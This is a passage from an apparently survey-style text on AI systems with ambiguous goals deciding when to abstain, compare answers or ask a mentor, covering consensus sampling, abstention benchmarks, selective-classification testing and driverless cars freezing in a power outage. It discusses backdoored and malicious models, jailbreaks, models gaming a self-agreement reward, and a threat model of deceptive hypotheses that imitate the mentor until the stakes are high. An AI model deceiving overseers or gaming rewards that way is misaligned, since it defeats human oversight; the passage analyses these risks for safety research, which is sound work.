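A small group of validators is enough, by a symmetry argument. Suppose we draw 39 validators and one challenger at random from the same collection of policies. On any recording, the challenger is no more likely than any validator to be the first to disagree with the acting policy, so the chance that it disagrees before all 39 is at most 1 in 40. Goel and colleagues use game theory to turn this into a guarantee against every consistent policy, including the expert's own.

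The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of a run or the number of candidate policies. For a million candidates, 95% confidence and a tolerance of 5%, the theorem requires at most 280 validators. With about 155,000 demonstrations, the agent then stops in at most 5% of runs in the training environment. With the same number of recordings from the new environment, the agent's expected cost before it stops exceeds the expert's by at most about 18% of the largest possible cost of a run. Applying Rejectron separately to each step would require far more demonstrations, because the number needed would grow with the square of the number of steps.

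Policies that choose actions at random need a different test, since two of them can differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. For these policies, SeqRejectron adds up a measure of the difference at each step and stops the agent when the total passes a limit. If one policy goes left or right with equal probability and another goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, each step adds about 0.02, so a limit of 0.1 stops the agent after five steps. Goel and colleagues also bound the loss for this version when the expert takes over and finishes the run, which accounts for the risk that the agent hands over a situation the expert can't repair.

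In CoinRun, a policy that seeks the wall and one that seeks the coin both match every training demonstration. If the validators included one of each, the agent would stop where their routes diverge, before it passed the coin. However, the guarantee depends on recordings of an expert in the new levels, and in CoinRun those recordings would nearly reveal the intended goal, because every successful one would end at the coin.

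## Language models that abstain, compare answers or ask

A CoinRun agent has to infer its goal from rewards. A language model usually gets its goal as an instruction in words, but the instruction can be just as ambiguous. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of incomplete instructions. For example, they changed a request for a file's line count to a request for a suitable summary, which could mean a line count, a word count or a paragraph about the contents.

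Here the hypotheses are possible interpretations of the user's request, and the model defers by asking the user or declining. The user is often a good mentor, because people usually know what they meant even when they couldn't do the task themselves.

Nobody can list every interpretation of a sentence, so developers compare multiple answers from one model or answers from different models.

### Consensus sampling

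Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose returning only answers that enough of the models could also have produced. Their algorithm requires models that can report how probable any given answer is. It takes *k* models, a number *s* of them that the builder assumes are safe, and a limit *R* on the number of attempts:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an answer from it.
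2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models gives to this answer.
3. Divide the average of the *s* smallest probabilities by the average of all *k*, and return the answer with that probability.
4. Otherwise, try again. After *R* failed attempts, abstain.

Suppose three models receive the request for a suitable summary, and the third is malicious. With *s* = 2, the algorithm works out as follows:

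| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance of acceptance once drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line count | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Word count | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Send the file to a stranger | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm draws the harmful answer a third of the time and always rejects it. Each attempt returns one of the other answers with probability 0.4, so after five attempts the chance of abstaining is about 8%.

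Kalai, Kalai and Zamir prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. In a single attempt, the chance of returning a particular answer is the average of the *s* smallest probabilities that the models give it. This is no more than the average probability that the *s* safest models give it. Adding up these chances over all unsafe answers shows that the risk of one attempt is at most the average risk of the *s* safest models, and making *R* attempts multiplies the risk by at most *R*. If *s* is 2, *R* is 10 and the two safest models each have a one-in-a-million risk, the risk is at most 1 in 100,000. The proof works for any set of unsafe answers, so nobody has to define the set or recognise its members.

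With *s* = 1, a single attempt follows the same rule as Cohen and colleagues' imitator, which takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives it. One malicious model can then block every answer by giving it a probability of zero. To limit abstention, the method needs a safe majority whose answers overlap. The overlap is found by taking the lowest probability that any safe model gives each answer and adding these up over all answers. It is 0.8 for the first two models in the table. If two of three models are safe and overlap by at least 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35% for *R* = 10 and 0.5% for *R* = 50. But raising *R* from 10 to 50 also multiplies the bound on risk by five.

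Overlap between models can shrink exponentially with answer length, since two good models rarely write the same long text. It is much larger for yes/no decisions and short factual answers, so a developer might do better to apply the method to a short statement of what the user wants, before any model starts on the task.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir tested consensus sampling on an image generator. Two of their three sources were the same ordinary model, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in every picture. Over 30 prompts, the method never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with *R* = 1 and on none with *R* = 4. The test is weak evidence about models from different developers because the two ordinary sources were identical and so overlapped completely.

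*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less often. When every attempt fails, it tosses a coin and either abstains or returns one of the rejected candidates. With a fair coin and *R* = 1, this variant would return the harmful answer in the table one time in six.

The method can fail to abstain when a request is ambiguous. Both safe models in the table split their probability between the same two readings, so the algorithm picks a reading more or less at random. It would always abstain if one model counted only lines and the other only words. In effect, it treats an ambiguity that appears in every model as if it were label noise.

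The method would also fail to stop a misreading that all the models share. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir describe a similar weakness to jailbreaks, prompts that trick models into unsafe answers, because some work on many models at once. The method protects better against a backdoor, which an attacker would have to plant in more than *k* − *s* of the models.

### Agreement within one model and between models

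Asking one model several times takes less compute. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had each of four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers.

This test detects answers that vary from one sample to the next. If 95% of a model's samples reflect the same wrong reading, two samples will agree about 90% of the time, nearly always on that reading, and most of a hundred samples would repeat it too.

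Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can make agreement less informative. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) had models invent tasks and judge eight times whether they could do each one, then rewarded them for the share of judgments that matched the majority. A model that made the same wrong judgment all eight times would have earned the full reward. The models' knowledge of their own limits improved on a separate test, but they also learned to invent overly simple or complex tasks on which agreement was easy, which Kale and Dhami had to filter out.

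Different models provide more independent evidence, though less than their number suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one data set, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

Choosing models from different families doesn't reliably help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models that judge other models' answers. Two copies of one model trained with different seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, but mixing families had no consistent benefit. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different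 sizes. A builder therefore has to measure how independent the errors are. This seems worth the effort because, in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the weights that a learned method gave to 15 models depended much more on the independence of their errors than on their accuracy.

The effect of shared errors depends on the rule for combining answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A system that answered only when all 15 agreed could therefore have been wrong on at most 1.6% of questions, though it might have abstained on many.

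### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

A model that can estimate its own uncertainty may still have learned not to report it. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with 5% confidence in its best guess has an expected score of 0.05 if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know", so always guessing gives it the best expected score.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t* points and abstaining scores 0, a model with confidence *p* expects

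*p* − *t*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. This is positive only if *p* is above *t*/(1 + *t*). The break-even confidence is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. It is Chow's rule with a loss of 1/(1 + *t*) for abstaining.

Most tests have no such penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, which favours models that guess. The 2026 paper proposes stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is zero and abstain when it is high.

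The same incentive operates during training. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that reinforcement learning on a set of school maths problems gives no reward to a response without the right number, even when declining was sensible. Ravikumar also rescored published results on factual questions for eight models from 2024. GPT-4o had the second-highest accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer it fell to sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. With this penalty, all eight scored lower than a model that always abstains would have.

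One objection is that developers have already made models better at abstaining by training them to be honest, without changing the benchmarks. Ravikumar accepts this but conjectures that such training helps mainly where a model recognises its own uncertainty. This is a serious limit when goals are ambiguous, because a model with 95% confidence in the wrong reading would still answer unless the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded 19.

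A question to the user is also worth more than a refusal, because the reply allows the model to go on and succeed. Suppose a question costs *q* points and the reply always settles the matter. Asking is then worth 1 − *q* points, which is better than answering if

(1 + *t*)(1 − *p*) > *q*.

With *q* = 0.1, the model should ask whenever its confidence is below 90%, even if errors carry no penalty. But when a test grades only a single response, nobody answers a clarifying question, so asking one scores 0. The 2025 paper also leaves ambiguous requests out of its definition of an error. Its example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The grader can't tell that the answer is wrong without knowing what the user meant.

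### How often current agents ask

Huang and colleagues solve that problem by writing down the intended task first. They took 48 computer tasks and made six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context (details such as which data source to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do) were either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. Each model ran every version of each task, including the complete one, three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

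| What was wrong with the instruction | Agent asked the user | Agent completed the task | Agent completed it within the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

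With complete instructions, the agents completed 76.5% of tasks within the constraints. They asked less than half as often about an ambiguous goal as about a missing one, perhaps because they could act on one reading of an ambiguous instruction. In at least 61% of the runs with an ambiguous goal, the agent neither asked nor succeeded. The results were most misleading when constraints were missing, because the agents finished as many tasks as with complete instructions but broke an unstated rule every time.

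How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the six kinds of incomplete instruction, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw but 3.0% in OpenClaw. Testing the model alone would therefore poorly predict whether the finished system asks.

Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much a reply would have helped. Where an agent had asked a question, they substituted the result the same system achieved with complete instructions. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from 0% to 3.2% for missing constraints, because so few agents had asked about the constraints.

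Agents also tend to ask late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for questioning the user and ran each on 100 sessions of office tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. By then, an agent may already have done something it can't undo.

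Training can raise these rates. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that explicitly telling agents to ask questions also helps. It used 100 programming tasks based on real freelance jobs. Each agent had to question a simulated client who knew all the requirements, then build the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without asking questions, 49% after asking and 75% when given all the requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, passed 67% after asking. Some of the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the client's replies. Depending on the model, agents gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements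 that the client had fully explained.

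## Testing a system that defers before it is deployed

A system that asks often may still ask in the wrong cases. Before deployment, a builder can test for this with five checks, starting with the trade-off between errors and coverage.

### Drawing the risk–coverage curve

Most systems that abstain give each answer a confidence score and withhold the answers that score below a threshold. The *selective risk* is the error rate on the inputs the system answers. The risk–coverage curve plots this rate against coverage for every possible threshold.

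Suppose a system labels ten test inputs, and a tester sorts its answers from most to least confident. The 4th, 8th and 10th answers are wrong.

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Risk with ideal ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% | 22% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |

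The ideal ordering puts every wrong answer last, so the system withholds those first. Seven answers are right, so the ideal risk is zero up to 70% coverage. No confidence score can do better without changing the answers. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, give a real example with photographs in 100 categories. Their network had a risk of about 29% at full coverage and 6% at half coverage, while the ideal ordering would have reached zero risk at 71% coverage.

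They summarize the curve by the area under it, the average selective risk over all thresholds, and subtract the area for the ideal ordering. For the ten inputs, this gives 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that the area gives too much weight to confident errors. With 1,000 test inputs, moving one error from the middle of the ranking to the top multiplies its contribution to the area by almost 11.

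To compare scoring methods, they prefer an area based on *generalized risk*, which counts wrong answers as a share of all inputs, including those the system declines to answer. Moving a single error from the middle of the ranking to the top then only doubles its contribution. But a builder who has already chosen a threshold should report the selective risk there, since generalized risk can be low just because the system seldom answers.

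An average curve can also hide a group of inputs on which abstaining doesn't help. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested models on five data sets in which a misleading feature usually predicted the label. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more. But when the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the misleading feature, accuracy on the worst group fell, because the model was more likely to be wrong about members of that group as its confidence rose.

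The same could happen with an agent that has learned to reach the wall. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test levels have a moved coin, and the agent fails all of them, along with 50 ordinary levels that it fails through clumsiness. If it defers on the 100 levels where it is least confident, it might avoid 45 of the clumsy failures but only two of the moved-coin failures. Its overall risk falls from 10% to 5.9%, but its risk on the 48 moved-coin levels it still attempts is 100%. A tester should therefore draw a separate curve for the inputs on which the candidate goals conflict.

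### Finding the cause of a shortfall

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance between the actual and ideal curves the *selective-classification gap*. In the table, it is 20 percentage points at 50% coverage. They bound it by the sum of five terms:

| Term | What goes wrong | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | even the best possible rule would get some accepted inputs wrong | several labels per input, to measure the noise |
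| Model limits | the model is right less often than the best possible rule | a larger or better pretrained model |
| Ranking error | the model accepts inputs it is likely to get wrong before ones it is likely to get right | an ensemble, or a score that uses the network's internal features |
| Sample size | the test set is unrepresentative by chance | more test data |
| Implementation and shift | training stops short of the best fit, or the inputs change | better training, tests for shift, data from the new setting |

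As printed for yes/no labels, the formula for model limits is zero wherever the model answers "yes", even if "yes" is usually wrong, so the bound can fail. Using the model's shortfall from the best possible accuracy fixes this. Noise and model limits then add up to the whole selective risk on their own, so the bound's terms overlap. A builder can use the terms to choose what to investigate, but not to divide the gap into exact shares.

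The experiments changed one cause at a time. More capable models generally had smaller gaps, and noisier data had larger ones. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the area of the gap was 0.107 for a language model with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for one with 12 billion. For the smaller model, the area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. Rabanser and Papernot sorted the questions by how far humans and language models agreed, so the 0.316 figure may partly reflect difficulty instead of noise.

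Making the confidence scores more accurate as probabilities barely reduced the gap. A correction that changes every 0.9 to 0.8 and every 0.7 to 0.6 leaves the answers in the same order, so the system still withholds the same ones first. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most because averaging their predictions changed that order. More severe corruption of the test images widened the gap and led the classifiers to give wrong answers with high confidence.

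They also describe how to detect ranking error by training a second network to predict the first network's mistakes from its internal features. If the second network predicts them better than the first network's own confidence does, the ranking can improve. But like other selectors that learn from past mistakes, the second network can't detect a wrong goal that caused none.

### Comparing with random requests

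Any trigger should do better than asking at random just as often. For separate answers, random abstention leaves the selective risk unchanged on average, so in the ten-answer example the risk would stay at 30% at every coverage. A confidence score is useful only to the extent that its risk-coverage curve lies below this constant level.

The combined accuracy of the system and its mentor should also be compared with the accuracy under random deferral at the same rate. If a model is right 70% of the time and its mentor 95%, deferring a random 20% of cases raises the combined accuracy to 75%. A trigger that reaches 76% at the same rate is only one point better than random deferral. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) includes random deferral among five ways of choosing which of 1,218 test prompts to pass to another model. On 100 of the prompts,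 the small model was right and the other model was wrong, so deferring any of them would have introduced an error.

When an agent takes a sequence of actions, comparing its trigger with random requests also exposes a trigger that fires too late, as it did with the confidence triggers that Trinh and colleagues tested. Suppose an agent passes the coin at step 50 of a 100-step level, but would stop there if it got help at any of the ten steps before. A trigger that fires only near the wall might make ten requests in the last ten steps, all useless. An agent that asks at each step with probability 10% also makes ten requests on average, but has a 65% chance of getting help in time.

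The overall rate of asking doesn't show this difference. A tester also needs to record whether the system first asks for help before the last step at which help could prevent the error. If the error is irreversible, doing better than random requests is still not enough. Danesh and colleagues tune the trigger beforehand with a weakened agent, but this doesn't help much if that agent has the same wrong goal.

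### Planting a known ambiguity

None of these checks can detect a wrong goal if the test inputs resemble the training data. If no test level is distinguishing, in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' sense, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly gets a perfect score. Its risk–coverage curve is flat at zero, and adding more levels of the same kind only makes the tester more confident in that result.

Holding back some of the training levels for testing doesn't solve the problem. If one level in 10,000 distinguishes the goals, a random test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. The test must deliberately include cases where the goals conflict, but a builder may not know which unintended goals fit the real training data. They can still plant an ambiguity they do know about:

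1. Choose two goals, such as the coin and the wall, and train the system only on data that fit both.
2. Build test levels where the goals require different actions, and mark the last step at which the agent can still achieve either one.
3. Make the coin the intended goal in half of the test runs and the wall in the other half. Tell only the mentor which one applies.
4. Add control levels that look equally unfamiliar but where both goals still require the same actions, for example with a new background colour.
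5. Count how often the system defers before the marked step, after it, or not at all.

The moved-coin experiments of Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues were early tests of this kind, but their agents couldn't defer. With that option added, the outcomes mean different things:

| What the system does | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Defers before the marked step, but acts alone on control levels | It detects this ambiguity. |
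| Defers on both kinds of level | It may be reacting to anything unfamiliar. |
| Pursues the intended goal without asking | It guessed right, and would fail if the other goal were intended. |
| Pursues the other goal without asking | Its hypotheses omit the intended goal, or its rule for acting ignores it. |
| Asks only after the marked step | The trigger is too late. |
| Dies or gets stuck | It lacks skill, and the run reveals little about its goal. |

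Switching the intended goal between test runs matters because an agent's inductive bias may happen to favour the right goal. An agent that always collects the coin and never asks would pass every test in which the coin was the goal. If the goal is switched in half of the runs, the agent fails those runs.

Control levels need to match the test levels in everything else that might trigger a request. The CoinRun helper called the expert near ledges, so a fair control would include ledges but leave the coins unmoved. After the mentor has answered, a tester can also run a second level with the same intended goal. A system that learns from answers should pursue that goal without asking the same question again.

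A pass is evidence only about ambiguities like the planted one. The two planted goals may depend on features that the network learns easily, while the real ambiguity depends on something it barely represents, as seems to have happened with the coin in the CoinRun agent. Developers can also tune a system until it passes a familiar test. It is therefore better to plant several ambiguities of varying difficulty and keep some of them secret from the developers until the final test.

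### Auditing the cases the system handled alone

People can check a random sample of the cases in which the system acted without asking to estimate how often it errs in them, because its questions don't show these errors.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper limit on the error rate after *n* checks without an error. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported series of operations without a complication, for *n* above 30. If a system makes no errors in 3,000 checks, the upper limit is 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 errors in a million decisions.

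If the checkers find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16% for 3,000 checks. If they notice only half of the errors, the limit after finding none is 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

The same calculation applies to a part of a risk–coverage curve with no observed errors. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, the model was wrong on 7.3% of all prompts, 2.6% of the 80% it was most confident about, and none of the 35% it was most confident about. That last group had 427 prompts, so the upper limit on its error rate is about 0.7%. This limit is somewhat too low if a reader singles out the group because it had no errors.

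The limit applies only to inputs like those in the sample. If all 3,000 checks come from levels where the coin is at the wall, a wall-seeking agent passes every one. If 1% of the checks come from levels with a moved coin, there are only 30 of them, and even if the agent passes them all, the upper limit for that group is about 10%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 checks with a moved coin.

Audits can continue after deployment, when new kinds of input may appear. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that sees the right answer only when it abstains. It abstains on a random share *p* of the cases it could answer, and discards any hypothesis that a revealed answer contradicts. A wrong hypothesis therefore makes about 1/*p* mistakes on average before a random check catches it. If people checked 1% of a million cases,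 they would do 10,000 checks, and each wrong hypothesis could still cause about 100 errors. If a single error could do permanent damage, the builder has to find the wrong hypothesis before deployment.

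## Whether agreement makes an ambiguous goal harmless

The claim that the whole procedure makes an ambiguous goal harmless rests on six premises:

1. The intended goal is among the hypotheses that the learner starts with, and it fits all the training labels.
2. The system compares all the hypotheses that fit the data, or at least a group that includes the intended goal.
3. An action is safe if the intended goal approves it.
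4. Waiting for an answer does no harm.
5. The mentor answers correctly.
6. The system asks few enough questions for the mentor to answer them all in time.

The system acts only when the action is acceptable under every hypothesis in the group. The intended goal is one of them, so the action is safe. When the system defers, waiting does no harm and a correct answer arrives in time. That answer can't contradict the intended goal, so the goal stays in the group and the same reasoning applies to the next decision. The system could still fall into a hole through clumsiness, but it would never do harm by pursuing the wrong goal.

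Since the logic is valid, any objection has to be to a premise.

### Leaving out the intended goal

If the intended goal is not among the hypotheses, they can all agree on a wrong answer. Taylor conceded in a talk for MIRI that the true hypothesis will usually be missing, because a learner can't hold a complete model of the universe.

This matters less for a learner that only imitates a mentor. Its hypotheses describe the mentor, not the universe, and Michael Cohen pointed out in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that a builder can make the learner bigger than the mentor. Cohen and colleagues also suggest a very broad hypothesis class that includes every program that computes a policy in linear time, with more prior weight on shorter programs.

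A broad class of hypotheses gives the true one little prior weight. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Christiano put the prior weight of the correct model of a person at probably less than 2^(−10¹⁴), and in the worst case the number of questions grows with the inverse of that weight. Cohen replied that most wrong hypotheses fail quickly, and guessed that at least half of those with more weight than the truth would fail to predict even one ordinary paragraph of text. As long as that continues, each observation halves the number of such hypotheses, so the number of observations grows only with the logarithm of the inverse weight. With Christiano's figure that still means 10¹⁴ halvings, so the learner would have to eliminate most of these hypotheses using existing records before it started asking anybody questions.

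A broad hypothesis class also has to include the relevant variables. Taylor and colleagues note that a Bayesian tank classifier with a variable for how much light levels matter would automatically become unsure about Soviet tanks on cloudy days, but they say that having the right variables is quite difficult in practice. If the builder doesn't suspect that light matters, adding many other variables won't help. Agnostic KWIK learning drops the assumption that the class contains the true hypothesis, but this makes learning much slower.

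### Comparing too few hypotheses

Even if the class contains the intended goal, the system may never compare it with other hypotheses. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes a hypothetical classifier that has already settled on brightness as the sign of a tank. To find out how bright a picture has to be, it shows the user fields of random pixels at intermediate light levels. The user, not knowing what these are for, labels them all "not tanks". The classifier learns that only quite sunny pictures show tanks.

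This learner asks questions and gets correct answers, but all its hypotheses are versions of one idea. Networks in an ensemble often share a bias too. Arbital suggests blocking the concept the system has already learned and checking whether it can learn a substantially different one. D-BAT does something similar, with the mixed results described earlier.

Christiano raised a related problem about computation in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Training a neural network resembles a search for the single most probable hypothesis, and efficient systems will probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Running all the plausible ones could multiply the computation needed for every decision. Kosoy thought efficient algorithms could probably consider several hypotheses, and suggested a neural version of fitting the data twice, which would train a second model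 to give the opposite prediction and compare how easily the two models train.

Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment" for the problem of whether a trained system pursues the goal it was trained on, was more doubtful. He cited evidence that networks from the same basic training process behave very similarly, and that they are likely to become more similar as they get larger. If so, premise 2 gets harder to satisfy as systems improve. Rohin Shah, who wrote *Goal Misgeneralization* with colleagues, thought that Cohen's method did something like solve the problem for an idealised Bayesian learner, but mostly didn't address what makes it hard in practice.

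### Hypotheses that agree until it matters

The most disputed objection concerns hypotheses that model the learner itself. A hypothesis is a program that makes predictions, and a complicated enough one could simulate a reasoner with its own aims. In Shah's example, a simulated alien civilisation realises it is in a simulation. It predicts the mentor correctly so that the learner keeps trusting it, then makes a harmful prediction when the stakes are high.

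If premises 1 and 2 hold and the learner requires unanimity, no number of deceptive hypotheses can cause a harmful action, because that action is unacceptable under the intended goal. They can only make the learner ask more questions. The risk comes from the rules that builders add to reduce those questions. Hubinger described a case in which the deceptive hypotheses start with more weight than the true one and imitate it perfectly. Once the learner no longer consults the true hypothesis, they all recommend the same harmful action at the same time.

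Cohen answered that the true hypothesis very probably never drops out if the cut-off is low enough, and the theorem about the relative cut-off supports this. The dispute is then about the number of questions.

Cohen observed that ruling out one deceptive hypothesis requires only one question, even if it has many times the weight of the true one, because a single answer refutes it. The number of questions therefore depends on how many deceptive hypotheses there are. Christiano replied that a large difference in weight implies a large number of them. If the shortest deceptive program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, padding it with up to 100 meaningless bits gives about 2¹⁰⁰ deceptive programs that are no longer than the honest one. For models a trillion bits long, a gap of 100 bits wouldn't be surprising.

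Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether the deceptive hypotheses would all err at different times, which is the worst case for the mentor. Cohen thought they would not, because a hypothesis that errs early is eliminated and gains nothing from using up the mentor's answers for the others. Christiano argued that if they all waited for the best moment, the learner would be sure to ask then, so other moments would become more attractive. If the mentor can answer a billion questions and there are a billion competent deceptive hypotheses, Christiano expected the learner to suffer at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity allows. Cohen replied that a learner with a low cut-off asks whenever a plausible hypothesis disagrees with the rest, so no such opportunity exists unless the operators raise the cut-off after the billionth question.

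Cohen seems right that the theorem holds as long as nobody changes the cut-off. But people who have answered a billion questions have a strong reason to change it, and nobody can yet measure how many deceptive hypotheses a real prior contains.

Bengio and colleagues try another approach in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Instead of waiting for hypotheses to agree, they argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor in the first place. Their predictor estimates the probability that statements are true, and its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. To bring about a complicated harm, it would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way over many queries. The paper proves that

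P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If randomly initialized predictors are grouped by training loss, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* limits how much training can increase that share. Suppose a harm requires 30 false reports that an action is safe, and a random predictor gives each one independently with probability 0.1. Then *R* is 10⁻³⁰, and even if training multiplies it by 10²⁰, the bound is one in ten billion.

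However, the errors may not be independent. If a predictor has learned that the goal is the wall, that one mistake would make it report on every level that running past the coin is safe. If 1% of predictors at some loss level make that mistake, *R* can be 0.01 whether the harm needs 30 false reports or 3,000. The paper argues that *R* and *C* are small but doesn't prove it, and *R* might not be small for simple proxy goals.

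Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to the Bayesian posterior and doesn't establish that the posterior reflects the relevant dangers. This limit is central for an ambiguous goal, since the posterior may give the intended goal very little weight. The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, agents that people build on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design only partly addresses the possibility that a system has knowledge it can't put into words.

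### Safe steps that add up to harm

Premise 3 can fail if approval covers only one action at a time. Kosoy noted in the 2021 discussion that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a harmless hypothesis. For example, one safe plan may steer left around an obstacle and another may steer right, but following the first half of one plan and then the second half of the other can lead straight into the obstacle.

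Small differences can also build up. In the earlier example, Cohen and colleagues' imitator goes left with probability 0.5, right with probability 0.3, and otherwise asks the mentor. If the mentor goes right 30% of the time, the pair goes right with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. Until the mentor's answers show which policy is correct, an event that requires ten right turns in a row is therefore about six times as likely as if the mentor had acted alone. This is why Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers whole courses of events instead of single actions.

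A builder can therefore make the premise hold by using each hypothesis to evaluate an action together with what the system will do afterwards. This requires predicting the system's later choices accurately. Kosoy added that a person taking an action and an AI taking the same action are physically different events, so a plan that is safe when the mentor carries it out may not be safe when the system does.

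### When waiting does harm

A car that stops on a motorway to ask a question can cause a crash. In a proposal for reducing the number of questions, Kosoy explicitly assumed that asking can't make safe behaviour unsafe, but added that readers should question this assumption.

San Francisco saw a milder version of this failure on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the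 congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told the cars to pull over.

The cars' goal was not ambiguous, but the case shows how premises 4 and 6 can fail together. Suppose a fleet normally sends 10 requests a minute and its staff can answer 20. If a power cut raises the rate to 50, then after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Averages from normal days would have suggested that the staff had twice the capacity they needed.

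Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the support system treats every car as independent.

One remedy is to apply a single answer to every copy of the system. Waymo's fix works partly this way, giving the whole fleet information about outages so that the cars can cross dark intersections more decisively. But one wrong answer can then mislead the whole fleet.

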